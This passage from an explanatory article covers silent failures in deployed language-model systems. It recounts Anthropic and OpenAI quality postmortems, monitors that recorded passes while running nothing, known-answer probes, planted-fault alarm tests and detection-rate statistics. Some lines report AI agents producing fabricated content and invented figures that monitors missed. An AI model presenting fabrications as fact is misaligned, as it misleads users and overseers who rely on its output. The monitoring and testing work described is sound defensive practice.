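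An average score can miss such a bug. Suppose a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to get a good answer. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 points. Even in the worst hour, when the bug affected 16% of requests, the rate would fall by only 3.2 points. Some users fared much worse than average because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

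Anthropic blamed its reliance on noisy evaluations and promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

Seven months later, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three more changes. One was the bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, had made it hard to reproduce. Another was an instruction to keep replies short, which passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only after users complained, and one of them showed a 3% drop. The third was a lower default for how long the model reasons. Anthropic had announced that change and knew it would reduce quality somewhat, but misjudged how much users would mind.

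OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. The team found several small faults but no single large cause. The faults included slightly worse results on older hardware and a bug, affecting less than 0.25% of sessions, that made replies switch language mid-sentence.

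In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside user, says the investigation missed at least one fault. Since 1 October 2025, programs started by Codex could receive different environment variables (settings that a program inherits) from those in the user's terminal. Fitch says the software fell back to other behaviour without an obvious error, and only on some computers. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026.

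| Fault | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters appear in Claude's answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Code reasons for less time by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code keeps its replies too short | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 |
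| Codex passes on the wrong settings | 1 October 2025 to 8 January 2026 | 99, until Fitch's report |

Except in the last row, these periods end when the company fixed or reversed the change, so they include the time it took to find the cause. The fix for the misrouted Claude requests did not reach every platform until 18 September.

### How monitors fail silently

A monitor is also software, and it can fail without reporting an error. In Wu's assistant, 67 governance checks did nothing for months. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field, but these 67 stored it in another. The program found no code, ran an empty instruction and recorded a pass.

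Another program counted failed checks. A check that crashed had the status "error" instead of "fail", so the program did not count it and reported that all the rules held.

The 60-day backup failure lasted so long partly because macOS blocked the diagnostic tools as well as the backup. It denied scheduled jobs access to the external disk. The tools meant to find the cause were also blocked and returned empty output, which was recorded as normal during the diagnosis. The operators disproved six explanations before they found the denials in the system log. Their tools now record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

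Three alarms failed together during a nine-hour outage of the assistant's gateway, which delivers its messages:

- A filter for quiet hours blocked both alert channels, including the one for emergencies.
- A program that checked the gateway wrote a warning to a log but sent no alert.
- A restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway worked.

An outage is normally a loud failure, but it becomes silent if every alarm fails. A monitor that uses a language model can also make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Wu added a model that reviewed the previous day's output, and it found real faults, including a fabrication. It also wrongly reported that a text was cut short, when only the sample it had reviewed was incomplete.

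### What checks can predict

Wu went back over the first 15 incidents and asked how much the governance checks had helped.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Existing checks could have fully caught the problem beforehand | 0 of 15 |
| Existing checks could have given a partial warning | 2 of 15 |
| Nobody had considered checking for this kind of problem | 12 of 15 |
| Checks added afterwards would block a repeat, at least in part | 13 of 15 |

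The study included only incidents that the automatic checks had missed, so the zero is little evidence of how well those checks work. The 12 incidents are more informative because no check covered the problem, so using the existing checks more carefully wouldn't have caught them.

The 13 of 15 figure is the operators' own judgement, but other evidence supports the view that checks are better at preventing repeats than at finding new problems. When the operators fixed a missing line of code in one place without adding a check, the same mistake appeared in eight scripts two days later. When they wrote an automatic scan of all the code for a problem, it did not recur during the study. New forms of silent failure, however, kept appearing at roughly the same rate.

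A team can therefore get steadily better at blocking known failures without getting better at finding unknown ones.

### Sending requests with known answers

Known-answer requests extend the idea of fixed test queries from the document search to the whole live system, from the customer's message to the final effect. The shop could proceed as follows:

1. Choose about 20 requests that together use every tool and document index. One might ask how long customers have to return an item, and another might request a $1 refund on a test order.
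2. Have a person look up each answer in the original source, and record the date and who is responsible for updating it.
3. Send the requests every hour through the same entry point that customers use, from a test account with ordinary permissions.
4. Use ordinary code to check the results, for example that the reply says "30 days" and that the payment ledger contains the refund.
5. If a request fails, save its trace and send it again. Raise an alarm after two failures in a row, and review single failures every week.
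6. Raise an alarm if a request did not run, or if nobody has confirmed its expected answer for a month.

The third step matters because a test can easily take a different path from real traffic. After its 2026 postmortem, Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. Single failures matter in the fifth step because a fault on a few servers would look random.

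*Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, a newsletter article, describes a public monitor called LiveNerf. It asks Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 hard questions every day through Claude Code, and also tests a second model as a control. It found no change up to 23 October 2026. But LiveNerf sets the reasoning effort itself, so it would not detect a change to the default effort, and such a change was one cause of the complaints about Claude Code that spring. LiveNerf's author also flags eight of the expected answers as probably wrong and 30 questions as ambiguous, and repeats the analysis without them.

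Small test sets also give noisy scores. If a model answers 70% of 78 questions correctly on average, chance alone can move one day's score by up to about 10 percentage points either way. Averaging the scores over 30 days reduces this to about 2 points. Such a test can quickly reveal a broken index that makes many answers wrong, but it takes weeks to reveal a 3-point drop.

### Planting faults to test an alarm

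Known-answer requests test only the system, so to test the monitor, a team has to break something on purpose and see whether the alarm goes off. Wu does this for every new check, and found the 67 empty ones when a deliberate fault did not set off an alarm. The same method exposed checks that searched the code for a required piece of text and always found it, because the searched code included the check itself, which contained that text.

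*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) places small programs between an agent and its tools, model calls and other agents. Each can alter what passes through without any change to the agent. A team could test an alarm for ignored filters in this way:

1. Run the system without a fault and confirm that the alarm stays off.
2. Intercept one search and return the unfiltered results with status 200.
3. Record when and where the fault occurred, in a file that the monitor can't read.
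4. Confirm that the alarm reaches the person on duty, by the same route as a real one.
5. Remove the fault and confirm that the alarm stops.

The team should use a test account or a copy of the system, so no customer gets a wrong answer. The record in the third step is necessary because planted faults don't always occur. In Kraishan's experiment, faults that removed a tool or renamed a parameter took effect in only 71% to 74% of trials, even though they targeted tools from a known solution to the task. Kraishan excluded the trials where no fault occurred, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. Counting the excluded trials as missed faults would make a monitor look worse than it is.

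### What 45 out of 50 means

Suppose that 50 planted faults take effect and the monitor catches 45. Its estimated detection rate is 90%, but another set of 50 could give a different result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.9, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 79% to 96%.

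The formula assumes that the 50 faults are independent, so it doesn't apply to ten copies each of five faults. Paul and Nandy report that their checks between components caught 73% of silent failures, plus or minus 6 points. They ran 100 trials for each fault, but planted only one fault for each of their 23 failure modes. The narrow margin therefore doesn't show how well the checks would catch a different fault with the same failure mode.

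A single detection rate can also hide large differences between types of failure. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) first assumed that a judge model would catch 90% of failures, then measured 54.8%. The judge caught all 21 cases where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases with corrupted content. A team should therefore report a separate rate for each type of failure.

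### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults measure detection only for the types that somebody thought to plant. If these types make up a share s of real faults, the overall detection rate is:

s × rate for planted types + (1 − s) × rate for all other types

If the planted types make up a share s = 40% of real faults, and the monitor catches 90% of faults of those types, its overall detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. Planting more faults of the same types doesn't narrow this range, and a team usually doesn't know s.

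The detector in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* caught all 32 planted silent failures with one model and all 21 with another. But the planted faults withheld exactly the tools that the detector's rules check for, so the paper warns that the perfect score holds "by construction" and applies only to faults of this kind.

Dubey tested the same monitors on planted and unplanted failures. The monitors learn what normal runs look like and flag runs that differ. On planted faults, they reached an AUROC of 0.885 with one model and 0.794 with another. Dubey then ran 30 tasks without planting any faults, and 11 failed. On these, the AUROC was 0.31 to 0.42, worse than random guessing, and the monitors caught only one of three invented figures. In seven of the other failures, the run stopped without an answer, and a five-line program that checks for a missing answer caught all seven.

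Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate. Dubey also made the model's output more random in these runs than in the monitors' training data, which probably explains part of the drop. But the rules that Panthi and Abdelfattah learned from normal responses also did much worse on faults written by someone who hadn't seen the rules.

This is why a team can't use the detection rate to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose a monitor with a 90% detection rate in testing catches only a third of the faults that actually occur. If it finds 18 real faults in a month, there were 54, not the 20 that the 90% rate would suggest.

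Real failures make a better test if they weren't used to design the monitor. Dubey wrote two simple checks after reading one batch of failed runs. One recalculates the agent's stated total, and the other confirms that the agent made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures in that batch and 93% in a later one, with no false alarms in either. The 93% is the fairer estimate of how well the checks catch new failures, although both batches used similar tasks.

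### An alarm that doesn't depend on the system

If the shop's assistant sends its own alerts, a fault that stops the assistant also stops the alerts. Wu adopted the rule that an alarm must not depend on the component it monitors, and now sends alerts about the gateway through a second channel. A team can apply the rule like this:

1. Run the monitor on a different computer from the system, with its own login.
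2. After each run, have the monitor send a message to a separate service, stating how many checks it ran and how many records it examined.
3. Have that service alert someone if the message is late or if either number falls sharply.
4. Exempt urgent alarms from quiet hours.
5. Send a test alarm every month and require the person on duty to confirm it.

The late-message alert would have caught the monitoring script that stopped for seven days. The counts would reveal a monitor that has lost access to its data, but they would have missed the 67 empty checks because those all counted as completed. Only a planted fault or a review of the checks' code could have revealed them.

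### Reading the output on a schedule

The operators of Wu's assistant set aside 30 minutes a week to read its output as a user would, with no programming allowed. They looked at how many alerts there were, how promptly messages arrived, how much useful information the messages contained and how good the replies were. By reading the output this way, they continued to find more silent failures than the automatic checks did.

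For the shop, a weekly session could follow these steps:

1. Open the assistant on an ordinary phone and read a random selection of recent conversations, with customers' personal details removed.
2. List the messages that should have arrived that week, such as refund confirmations, and look for any that are missing.
3. Check three factual claims against their sources. A reader who doesn't open the current return policy will probably accept "60 days".
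4. Write a check for each fault found, then plant the same fault to confirm that the check works.

Users read far more output than any employee can, so making their complaints easy to investigate also helps. Tibo reports that OpenAI changed the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. With this and other new tools, the team began sorting through more than 100 reports a day.
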